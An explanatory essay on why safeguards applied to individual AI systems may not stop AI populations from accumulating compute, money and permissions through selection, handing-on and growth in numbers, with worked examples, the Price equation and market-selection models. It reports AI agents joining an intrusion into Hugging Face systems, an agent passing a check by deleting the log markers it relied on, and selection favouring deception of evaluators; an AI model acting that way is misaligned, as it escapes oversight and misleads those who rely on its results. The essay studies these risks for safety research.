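# Why safeguards on individual AI systems may not stop AI populations from accumulating resources

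## Safeguards on one AI system and the question about many

Much AI safety research is about how to build a single AI system that accepts correction, keeps to its task and has the goals its makers intended. Researchers have proposed safeguards such as corrigibility, myopic training, impact penalties and audits of a model's goals. Each system is also part of a population, meaning all the AI systems deployed in some domain, whoever runs them. A population's make-up can shift even if none of its members change, because people keep some systems and retire others. This process can lead to resource accumulation, which is growth in the compute, money, data, permissions and infrastructure that the systems hold or direct.

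A hypothetical company runs 4,000 AI assistants for purchasing, advertising and customer support. Every assistant shuts down when a manager tells it to, works on one task at a time, has few side effects outside that task and has passed an audit of its goals. Each has a monthly allowance for computing time and outside services. The allowance is $5,000 for 3,800 of them and $50,000 for the other 200, which came from a department that happened to set it higher. Together, the assistants direct $29 million a month.

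Every quarter the managers compare the assistants by revenue and replace the weaker ones with new assistants that have the same settings as the stronger ones, including the allowance. Assistants with more to spend tend to bring in more revenue, so suppose that each review doubles the ratio of large-allowance to small-allowance assistants. The ratio starts at 1 to 19 and reaches 256 to 19 after eight reviews, or two years. About 3,720 assistants then have the large allowance, and the fleet directs about $188 million a month, six and a half times the original sum. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If each review raised the ratio by only 20 per cent, the total would reach about $53 million.

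The number of assistants has not changed. None of them has asked for more money, and the off switch works on all of them. The company still owns the money and may be happy with how it was spent. But the managers were selecting for revenue, and no one decided that the fleet should direct six times as much money. Any trait that an inspection found in one of the assistants would already have been present in the fleet on the first day.

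### What each safeguard promises

A corrigible system accepts correction, including shutdown and modification, without resisting or evading it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and at Oxford introduced the idea to AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) gives their definition: a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies the term to goals, calling a goal corrigible if it gives the system no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. Corrigibility is meant to let people stop or change the system whenever they choose. Nayebi (2026) explains that it is attractive partly because developers need not write down all of human value in advance, so long as the system stays open to correction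 when it goes wrong.

Myopic training produces a system that values only results within a short window, such as one step or one task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, gives it a reason to influence every later stage of an episode. *MONA* proves that its agent has a reason to influence its present situation and reward, but not later ones. A myopic system will therefore not give something up now to be better placed later, which removes the ordinary motive for stockpiling resources.

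An impact penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's score when it changes the world relative to a baseline, such as the world as it would have been had the system done nothing. Suppose a purchasing assistant could fill an order by buying either the goods or the supplier. With a well-set penalty, buying the supplier would lower the assistant's score by more than filling the order would raise it. The penalty is meant to keep this system from making large changes in pursuit of a small goal.

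Auditors try to find out what goals a model has by questioning it, watching how it behaves in staged situations and, where they have access, examining its internal workings. If the auditors have done their job, a clean audit means that this model has no hidden goal its developer would object to.

### Selection needs no plan

A variant is a version of an AI system that differs from others in a trait its successors can keep. Selection means that some variants last longer, or leave more copies and successors, because of their traits. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection in 1970. Members of the population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance), and the differences must affect how many successors each variant leaves (unequal reproduction). Hendrycks (2023) applies these conditions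 to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, as part of an argument that selfish systems will tend to win out.

The invented fleet meets all of these conditions, and the growth stops if any of them fails. If all the assistants had equal allowances, copying one rather than another would change nothing. If every assistant drew a new allowance at random each quarter, the winners of one review would have no advantage in the next. And if managers picked at random which assistants to copy, the mix would change, but not in a steady direction.

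Bacteria show how little else the process requires. Suppose a strain starts as one in a hundred of the cells in a flask and leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than its rivals. It will make up a little over half the cells after fifty generations and more than 99 per cent after a hundred, though the cells know nothing about the flask or their share of it. In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument about firms: those that happen to cover their costs survive and attract imitators, whether or not their owners understand why their methods are profitable.

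Traits can be inherited through imitation, without biological reproduction. Hendrycks's example is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as rivals such as Chrome improved, and Microsoft's browser, Edge, now runs on the same technology as Chrome. For AI systems, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares modified models or agents to biological offspring, and learned improvements that pass to later models to the inheritance of acquired characteristics. This second kind of inheritance is largely unavailable to bacteria but easy for software, because whatever a system learns during use can be passed directly to its replacement.

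Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this process with current AI in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They had twenty agents answer arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every correct answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

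Averaged across ten runs, accuracy in the first market rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, while output per answer roughly halved. The prompts that survived there contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory, so none could have adapted its strategy to the market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

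In a control, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may push prompts towards longer and more careful answers, which may explain some of the gain in the first market. The collapse in the token market went in the opposite direction, so it is better evidence of selection. The experiment is more limited as evidence about resources. Profit decided which agents left copies, but every agent received the same income per answer, and agents in the token market stayed solvent by using less. A market in which spending more brings in more, like the one in the invented company, could favour agents that use more, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not test one.

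### Who does the selecting

Outside a laboratory, most selection among AI systems happens through people's choices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and users create a selection pressure when they discard and replace systems according to their performance after deployment. The paper compares gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in training, to the development of a single organism. It compares decisions by developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine whether organisms survive and reproduce. The outer loop is the repeated choice of which deployed versions to keep, copy and train from. The paper describes gradient descent as the most salient pressure on today's systems and says that replacement after deployment "could become more relevant in future".

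They also distinguish selection from competition, which can be fierce even when nothing adapts. Two firms might compete hard for the same customers with AI systems that neither firm ever replaces or updates.

Customers, like companies, can drive the outer loop. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a population of users who choose and instruct their own assistants, with less successful users imitating more successful ones. It analyzes where this process tends to settle, but not how long a real population would take to get there. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. The managers in the invented company are breeders who select for revenue and, as a side effect, also select for large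 allowances.

A system need not want to spread for any of this to happen. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that systems whose behaviour supports more replication can become more common over successive generations. They also cite OpenAI's report of running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. That was one company's project and is evidence only of scale, but it makes a fleet of 4,000 look unremarkable.

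Their model also gives a reason to doubt that selection must work against people. A lineage is a system together with the successors that inherit its traits. Its members often share weights and hardware, so one failure can hit them all. If people then prefer to restore the lineages that have served them well, helpful lineages can do better in the long run, even though they grow more slowly in ordinary times. This advantage disappears when people are bad at telling which systems helped them, or when AI systems can recover without human assistance. Acquisitive variants are those that come to hold more resources than others, whether or not they aim to. Whether selection favours them in a given market is therefore an open question, and the answer depends on what the people choosing between systems reward.

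### Reasoning towards resources, and being selected for holding them

The best-known argument for expecting AI systems to gather resources starts from each system's own goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend, among other things, to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. A system that aims to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none once someone has switched it off. A capable planner with that goal will therefore seek computers and avoid being switched off, although neither is part of its goal.

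The four safeguards interrupt this chain of reasoning, each by acting on one system's goals or planning. A corrigible system does not resist being switched off or altered. Myopic training removes the later reward for collecting computers now, and an impact penalty discourages collecting them. An audit is meant to catch the goal that started the reasoning.

In the invented fleet there is no such reasoning to interrupt. A particular assistant has $50,000 a month to spend because an earlier assistant had that budget, did well at a review and served as the template. The assistant itself may have no view about money. Someone testing for Omohundro's tendency could, at least in principle, find it in a single system. The fleet's tendency exists only across reviews, in the difference between the assistants that managers copied and those they retired. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026)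 likewise argues that standard evaluations of individual agents cannot reveal that competition is driving the safer variants out of a population.

Scheming and selection can also work together. If a system that schemes for resources performs well enough that people keep and copy it, selection spreads the scheming. Effective safeguards prevent this, but selection can still act on ordinary differences between well-behaved systems, such as a larger allowance, a habit of renewing subscriptions or wider permissions.

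### The question

This section makes the generous assumption that every safeguard works exactly as designed on every system in the population. When MIRI announced the corrigibility paper, its researchers conceded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot prevent a system from gaming its reward within a single step. Safeguards in practice fall even further short. Lo and Zhao recount a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

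The assumption helps separate two kinds of failure. If resources accumulate only where a safeguard has failed, a better safeguard of the same type is the remedy. But if they accumulate even where every safeguard works, more reliable shutdown and better audits will not help, and a remedy has to change the variation, inheritance or reproduction rates in the population.

Can the total resources that a population of AI systems holds or directs grow even if every system is corrigible and myopic, is subject to an impact penalty, and has passed an honest audit? This might happen if variants that hold more resources last longer and leave more successors. If it can happen, which of the three conditions for selection does each safeguard leave unaffected?

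## Three ways a population can gain resources without any member planning it

The total resources held by a population of AI systems equal the number of systems multiplied by their average holding. Either figure can rise while an inspector who examines every system finds nothing wrong. The number rises when people deploy more systems, which increases the total even if each system holds no more than before (growth in numbers). The average can rise because acquisitive variants become more common (change in the mix), or because each system passes its holdings to a successor that adds to them (handing-on). Real populations will often show all three at once, but each has different limits, so it helps to follow them separately in one hypothetical population.

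Of the population's 1,000 agents, 990 hold 10 units of some resource and 10 hold 12. A rule forbids any agent to hold more than 15 units, and every agent follows it. The agents hold 10,020 units in total, an average of 10.02 each.

### Change in the mix

In each round, people replace every agent with successors of the same type, and agents holding 12 units get 10 per cent more successors than agents holding 10. The ratio of 12-unit to 10-unit agents starts at 1 to 99 and so grows by 10 per cent every round. The table shows the result for two cases. In the first, the population is kept at 1,000. In the second, there is no limit on numbers, and each 10-unit agent leaves one successor while each 12-unit agent leaves 1.1 on average.

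| Round | Agents holding 12 | Average holding | Total with 1,000 agents | Total with no limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10.02 | 10,020 | 10,020 |
| 50 | 54% | 11.08 | 11,085 | about 24,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 11.99 | 11,986 | about 1,660,000 |

With the population kept at 1,000, a hundred rounds of steady selection add less than 20 per cent, because once every agent holds 12 units there are no differences left to select on. Further growth would require new variants that hold 13 or 14 units, and whether these appear depends on how people build successors. The individual limit would still stop the average at 15 units, about 50 per cent above where it started. The company's fleet in the earlier example grew six and a half times because its best-funded assistants had ten times the allowance of the others. The growth possible from a change in the mix depends on the gap between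 the average member and the most acquisitive one, so a strict limit on individuals does restrain it.

### Growth in numbers

Now suppose that all agents leave equally many successors, and that people deploy 10 per cent more agents each round. The population passes 100,000 in the forty-ninth round. With the original mix, 100,000 agents hold just over a million units in total, a hundred times the starting amount, but no agent holds more than 12. This route requires no differences between agents and no inheritance. Nobody has to decide on the total either, since a thousand firms can each add a few agents for their own reasons. A limit on the total would catch this growth, but the limit of 15 units per agent would not.

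*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) separately tracks each type's abundance (how many there are) and frequency (its share of the population). In the standard biological model it starts from, outside constraints can change the population's size without changing the shares. The same is true in the table, where the 12-unit agents make up 54 per cent of the population at round 50 whether it has 1,000 members or more than 2,000. Someone who monitored only the shares could not tell whether the total had risen by a fifth or 166-fold.

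Population growth can also change which variants selection favours. In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages that help people gain an advantage because people restore them after failures. As the AI population grows, each instance receives less of this limited human support. If the population can also keep growing without human support, each instance eventually receives too little for selection to keep favouring helpful behaviour. The effect requires considerable autonomy, which Lo and Zhao assume for this case.

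### Handing-on

An AI system could start with nothing, gain one unit of resources, and leave it to a successor when its task ends and it shuts down. Each successor gains one more unit and passes on everything it has. After 100 systems the chain has 100 units, although no system gained more than one. Only one system was running at any time and all of them were alike, so the gain didn't come from an increase in the number of systems or a change in their mix.

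Whether an individual limit stops the chain depends on what it measures. If no system may hold more than 15 units, the chain stops growing at the fifteenth system, but a limit of 15 units on what each system may gain never applies, because each gains only one. The same is true of the 1,000 agents if each successor inherits its predecessor's holding and adds one unit. Under a limit on holdings, every agent reaches 15 units within five rounds and the total stops at 15,000. Under a limit on gains, the total after 100 rounds is 110,020, eleven times the original. Spending caps per task or per session are limits on gains, since they restrict one system during its run and reset for the next.

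*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* examines how learned improvements affect the speed of adaptation. A successor can inherit these improvements, and it can also inherit property, such as an account balance, a store of data or a set of contracts. To inherit property, the successor must take over the account, which is the obvious arrangement when a company replaces a purchasing agent with a newer version.

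### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates selection from changes between parent and offspring. It applies to any trait that can be measured, including how much an agent holds. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the standard form:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

z is an agent's holding, and w is the number of successors it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average holding from one round to the next. Δz is the change from an agent's holding to the average holding of its successors.

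The selection term, Cov(w, z), measures whether agents that hold more also leave more successors. It is positive if they do, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if holdings and successors are unrelated. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average change in holdings between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of successors, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains. An agent with no successor therefore adds nothing to this term, however much it would have passed on.

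In the first round of the example, agents leave 1.001 successors on average, since 99 per cent leave one and 1 per cent leave 1.1. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is 10.032, minus the product of their averages, which is 1.001 × 10.02 = 10.03002. That leaves 0.00198. Successors hold exactly what their predecessors held, so the transmission term is zero. Dividing 0.00198 by 1.001 gives a rise in the average of about 0.002. A direct count gives the same result. Of the 1,001 agents, 11 now hold 12 units, so the average is 10.022. The rise is small because the 12-unit agents are rare. Around the fiftieth round, when the two types are about equally common, the average rises by 0.047 a round, more than twenty times as fast.

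Price's equation is about averages, but a little algebra turns it into one about totals. For a population of N agents:

$$\Delta(\text{total}) = N\left[(\bar{w}-1)\,\bar{z} + \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)\right]$$

The parts inside the brackets are, from left to right, growth in numbers, change in the mix and handing-on. In the first round, with no limit on numbers, multiplying them by 1,000 gives 10.02, 1.98 and 0 units. They add up to 12 units, which is the holding of the one extra agent.

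The example also assumes that every successor of a 12-unit agent has 12 units, which makes sense if the units are a monthly allowance that somebody pays separately for each copy. But if people replace one agent that has 12 units in the bank with two successors, each can have only 6. In the formula, growth in numbers then contributes 12 units and handing-on contributes minus 12, so the total stays the same. A change in the mix can therefore raise the total only for resources that someone supplies again with every copy, such as allowances, permissions and computing quotas. Money and other property can still build up by handing-on if each successor adds something.

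### What the equation leaves open

Using the Price equation requires knowing the members of two successive populations, how much each member holds, and which ancestor each descendant came from. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists the same requirements. It applies the equation to chemistry and adds that Price thought selection could act on collections of inanimate objects. A company with full deployment logs could do the calculation every quarter, but it would have to count newly bought agents separately because they have no predecessor.

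The company could not learn from this result why acquisitive agents were spreading. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that high values of a trait may cause success, success may cause high values of the trait, or a third factor may cause both. Agents with larger allowances might earn more, leading managers to copy them. Or one department might write better prompts and also happen to be generous with budgets. The covariance could be the same in both cases, but a remedy that works in one might not work in the other. Telling managers to discount the effect of budgets when they compare agents would help in the first case. It would not help in the second, because managers would still copy the agents with better prompts, along with their larger budgets.

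The average holding also does not determine what happens later. A population in which every agent holds 10.02 units has the same average as the example, but it has no variation, so its mix cannot change. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) makes the general point that predicting later rounds requires the full distribution of the trait. Two quarters of data would show that the mix had shifted, but not how far it could go.

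The sign of the covariance is also an empirical matter. In the market that charged for tokens, which Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, agents that used less left more copies, so selection drove usage down. Harris describes a case in which the sign is certain. He defines an AI system's fitness, or reproductive success, as the amount of computing resource that people allot to its descendants. Fitness is then itself an amount of resource, so the covariance between the two is just the variance of fitness, which is never negative. If successors are exact copies, the average allotment therefore rises every round until only the best-supplied type already present is left. This is a version of a theorem the statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930, and it limits the average in the same way as in the example of the 12-unit agents.

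Harris doubts that AI systems which design their own successors would behave this way. A successor might have little in common with its parent, which makes the transmission term large and hard to predict. Without further assumptions, average fitness in his model need not rise and can even fall towards zero. So the equation can be used to work out how much of an increase came from selection and how much from inheritance, but it cannot show that AI populations will accumulate resources.

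### Wealth in markets

Economists have studied a related process that involves no copying. As traders save and invest, wealth moves towards those who use certain strategies. Lawrence Blume and David Easley of Cornell University coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for the claim that markets shift resources towards rational decision-makers.

Blume and Easley's 1992 paper on evolution and market behaviour gives each trader one rule for how much wealth to save and another for how to divide the savings among assets. A trader may follow a rule for any reason or none. Suppose that one rule gives its user's share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate in all circumstances, and that only one trader uses it. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), that trader eventually controls all the wealth, and prices settle as if nobody else were trading. Some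 rational traders choose rules that make their wealth grow too slowly, and they can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational person would adopt.

The later work gives traders preferences and beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that under certain conditions two characteristics alone decide who survives. One is the discount factor, the weight a trader puts on the next period compared with this one, which governs saving. The other is how close the trader's beliefs are to the truth. Attitudes to risk make no difference to survival. For the simplest case, in which the probabilities stay the same from period to period, the two combine into a survival index:

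$$s_i = \log\beta_i - I_\rho(\rho_i)$$

β is trader i's discount factor, and I is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the beliefs ρᵢ lie from the true probabilities ρ. It is zero for a perfect forecaster and positive for everyone else. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's ends up with a vanishing share of consumption.

An example adapted from *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows the mechanism. In each period, event A happens with probability 60 per cent, and otherwise event B happens. Two traders begin with equal wealth. Each period, both save 95 per cent of their wealth and bet the savings on A and B in proportion to how likely they think each is. The accurate trader bets 60 per cent on A, and the mistaken trader bets 50 per cent. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) when A happens and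 by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) when B happens. Over many periods the ratio grows by about 2 per cent a period, typically reaching 7.5 to 1 after 100 periods and about 150 to 1 after 250.

A higher saving rate can make up for worse forecasts. If the mistaken trader saves 97 per cent instead of 95, its survival index is −0.0506, compared with −0.0513 for the accurate trader, so the mistaken trader wins in the long run, though slowly. This follows from how the two traders save and bet, and neither needs to want to dominate the market.

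In the example of the 1,000 agents, each type's share is multiplied by its number of successors divided by the average number. Traders' shares of consumption in a market can change in a similar way. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, shows that when traders are equally patient and value consumption logarithmically, their shares can follow the replicator dynamics, a standard equation in evolutionary game theory. Each trader's share is multiplied by the probability the trader gave to what happened, divided by the share-weighted average of all traders' probabilities for it. The result requires some further conditions, chiefly that beliefs and events depend only on the current shares. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses the same type of market to study learning algorithms. In that market, if one agent's beliefs have lower relative entropy than every other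 agent's, that agent ends up with all the wealth.

These results apply only partly to AI populations. In the models with a fixed supply of wealth, a population of AI traders can gain only at the expense of traders outside it, so its total wealth would not change if every trader were an AI system. A single winner would also exceed any limit on individual wealth long before it took the whole market. But several traders can hold the same winning beliefs, and Blume and Easley note that their combined share of wealth then converges to one. If the group were large enough, each member's share could therefore remain small.

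A group whose members' shares of wealth are all shrinking to nothing can keep its total share up only if new members keep arriving, which is growth in numbers. The economists Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could gain wealth as a group even though a randomly chosen one eventually loses out, because a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to offset the others' losses. Blume and Easley reply that this depends on taking the number of traders to infinity before letting time run. In any market with a fixed, finite number of traders, if each overconfident trader's share shrinks to nothing, so does the group's.

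### Where market selection fails

*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists the conditions under which markets select for correct beliefs. Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade on every possible event. Traders must share a discount factor, and total consumption must stay within bounds. Markets can fail to select for correct beliefs if they are incomplete, if consumption grows too quickly, or if traders with mistaken beliefs are more patient than those with correct ones, as with the mistaken trader who saves 97 per cent.

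Their 2008 survey gives an example of a market with one asset, in which an informed trader correctly expects a return of 2 and an optimist wrongly expects 3. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the informed trader cannot bet against it because no other asset exists. The informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half at the first date to 16 per cent at the fifth and under 2 per cent at the eleventh. According to the survey, adding an asset that paid out in only one of the two events would make such bets possible, and the optimist would vanish in a suitably adjusted version of the example.

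Even when markets are complete, the result changes if total resources grow quickly enough. The outcome then also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to each trader. A trader for whom it loses value more slowly can overtake a better forecaster and end up with nearly everything. If AI speeds up economic growth, the bounded version may therefore not correctly predict which AI traders would win.

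Wealth can still concentrate despite these failures, as it does in the one-asset market, where it goes to the trader who saves more. But saving does not always keep a trader in the market. The survey also describes an incomplete market that drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs, which Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay analysed in 2006.

Firms provide a case closer to resource accumulation. In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner asked whether markets select firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain level of retained earnings. Because this caps its reserves, a run of losses will, with probability one, eventually exhaust them and the firm will fail. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving indefinitely. If the newcomers to a market are varied enough, after a long time practically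 all the surviving firms will not have maximised profits for their owners.

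## What the argument assumes about variation and inheritance

Dutta and Radner's result requires varied newcomers, and so does any lasting change in the mix of an AI population. In the example of the 1,000 agents, selection had almost no differences left to act on once nearly every agent held 12 units. Selection also cannot create the first difference. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a second 2026 paper by Lo and Zhao, makes this point about a population whose members never learn, where selection cannot introduce the better behaviour if no member has it at the outset.

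### Where new variants come from

Developers make the deepest changes when they train a new base model, which can change all of the model's behavior at once. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, is cheaper and changes less. Operators add more differences by writing prompts, connecting tools, setting budgets and granting permissions, so a company can run thousands of different setups on one model.

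AI systems now write some of their own successors too. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent built on a language model whose weights never changed. In each of 80 iterations, a program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read its test logs, proposed one change to its own code and made it. The new agent then took a coding test, and joined the archive if it could still edit code. On SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, the share solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

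Some of the inherited changes were better tools for viewing and editing files. Another was to attempt a task several times, which uses more computing, and have a model pick the best attempt. The choice of parents did not depend on how much computing they used. The experiment was about coding skill, not resources, but it shows how a practice that uses more computing can spread when people select only for results.

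*RSI-Anything* (2026) lists the parts that such methods change: an agent's code, its policies for choosing actions, its memories, its training environments and its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Several systems from 2026 extend the idea:

- AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe, rewrites an AI research agent. It keeps the changes that do best on hidden evaluations, and each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.
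- The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how well an agent's whole family of descendants performs, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).
- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents edit the procedure that writes their successors, so that this procedure is inherited as well.

The *Hyperagents* experiments also tested a version without a varied stock of agents, in which each new agent replaced the last. After 100 iterations, its median score for designing robot rewards was 0.116, against 0.372 for the version with an archive. All these agents ran on frozen models, and people had fixed the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

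### What a successor inherits

A carrier is any part of a deployed system that can store a trait and be copied: its weights, prompt, memory, tools or accounts. An audit of the model may not cover all of them. Carriers also differ in how accurately they pass on traits. Weights and budget settings are copied exactly, and so are prompts unless someone rewords them, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their simulated market. A newly trained base model inherits traits much less exactly, through its training data and its developer's methods.

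A trait can persist after the model it evolved with is replaced. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench run, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent using the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 33 and 23 per cent. The inherited code helped with both models, but much more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

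Copying errors weaken selection. If 5 per cent of the 12-unit agents' successors went back to holding 10, the type's growth advantage would fall from 10 per cent to 4.5. Errors can also decide which variant wins. Harris gives a formula from biology for the long-run growth of a type whose offspring differ from it by small random amounts:

$$\lambda = f_{max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}$$

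Here f_max is the fitness of a perfect copy, d is the number of traits that can vary, and ν is large when small errors do a lot of damage. With two traits, a delicate variant with f_max of 1 and ν of 1 has a growth factor of 0.38 a round. A sturdier variant with f_max of 0.6 but ν of 0.1 has a growth factor of 0.44, so it displaces the delicate one. Experiments with viruses have found this effect. Among AI systems, the effect would favour a large budget, which copies perfectly, over a bargaining skill that depends on the exact wording of a prompt.

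### New variants against a screen

A screen is a check that removes some share of acquisitive variants before the next round of deployment. Suppose that without a screen, acquisitive variants would leave 10 per cent more successors than ordinary agents, and that the screen removes 20 per cent of the acquisitive variants. They then leave 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 successors for every one that an ordinary agent leaves, or 12 per cent fewer. Suppose also that 1 per cent of ordinary agents' successors become acquisitive after the check, when an operator rewrites a prompt or raises a budget.

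Let x be the acquisitive share of the population. Each ordinary agent leaves 0.99 ordinary successors, and the average agent leaves 1 − 0.12x successors of either kind. The ordinary share stays constant when these are equal:

$$0.99 = 1 - 0.12x, \qquad x = \frac{0.01}{0.12} = \frac{1}{12}$$

Acquisitive variants therefore settle at about 8 per cent of the population. Starting from none, they reach 4 per cent after six rounds and 7.6 per cent after twenty. (If the changes came before the check, so that the screen caught some of them at once, the figure would be just under 7 per cent.)

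In general, the share of acquisitive variants equals the rate at which new ones appear divided by the reproductive disadvantage the screen imposes on them. Halving the rate therefore lowers the share as much as doubling the disadvantage. If the rate is 1 per cent, even a screen that caught every acquisitive variant would leave a share of 1 per cent, since new ones appear after each check. If the disadvantage were less than 1 per cent and acquisitive variants never changed back, ordinary agents would disappear, because they would turn acquisitive faster than selection removed the acquisitive ones.

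If one in twelve of the company's 4,000 assistants had the $50,000 allowance, monthly spending would be $35 million, compared with $20 million if none did. Spending would then stay at that level unless some of the new variants had even larger allowances.

### Harris's tree of programs

The calculation above assumes that one kind of change occurs at a low, steady rate. Harris's 2026 model covers the larger jumps that are possible when AI systems design their own successors. It treats every possible program as a point on an infinite tree, with branches leading to the successors it might design. The probability of each branch depends only on the program designing the successor, and evolution never returns to an earlier program. In the model, people cannot control what a program proposes, but they set its fitness by deciding how much computing power to allot to its descendants.

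A program's prospects then depend on its whole line of descent. Harris starts with one unit of program n and writes Z_n(s) for the amount of its descendants after s rounds. The lineage exponent is the long-run growth factor per round:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

If one lineage grows by 20 per cent every round, while another stands still for two rounds and then grows by 30 per cent a round, the first is larger for six rounds and smaller from the seventh. Their exponents, or long-run growth factors per round, are 1.2 and 1.3. Comparing immediate fitness would therefore favour the lineage that ends up smaller. Harris proves that the exponent never increases from a program to its descendants. Where all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent falls below that of the first program eventually becomes a negligible share of the population.

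Fitness can still fall to zero if each program designs exactly one successor and each successor receives a smaller allotment than the one before, because people then have no alternative to choose. Harris concedes that it seems odd for a capable system to design worse successors, but says a temporary decline may be a step towards later success. In a small example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent's ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents.

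Harris then adds a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then converges to the highest level that any reachable program attains or approaches. Locked copies of a high-fitness program keep growing at its full rate. In every round, at least a fraction η of unlocked programs' offspring are locked, so the locked copies eventually outgrow the unlocked programs.

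A company would come close to this if it kept a locked copy of every version in service and gave each one computing according to its results. Storing old versions would not be enough, because a locked copy must keep receiving resources. Since fitness here is an allotment of computing, convergence means that nearly every program ends up with about the most computing that people would give to any design within reach. People set this limit, though they may never have meant to apply it to the whole population.

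Harris also considers deception, assuming that fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators. Under locking with bounded fitness, the total can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so selection maximises deception along with capability. This result would not carry over directly if deceivers were worse at their work or lost their funding when caught. A perfect audit would remove the deceivers, but not the honest systems that score well by spending more.

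Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. But *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the log markers the check relied on. Harris accepts that systems may game automated tests and claims only that these tests would not select specifically for deceiving people. His model also leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different lineages.

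### How much learning speeds things up

Lo and Zhao's paper, dated November 2026, compares the speed of three kinds of adaptation. In their model, agents choose between two actions each generation, and only those whose choice suits the conditions leave successors. A lineage grows fastest over the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds. The probability that one of the actions succeeds then rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent. One agent in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest are still suited to the old ones.

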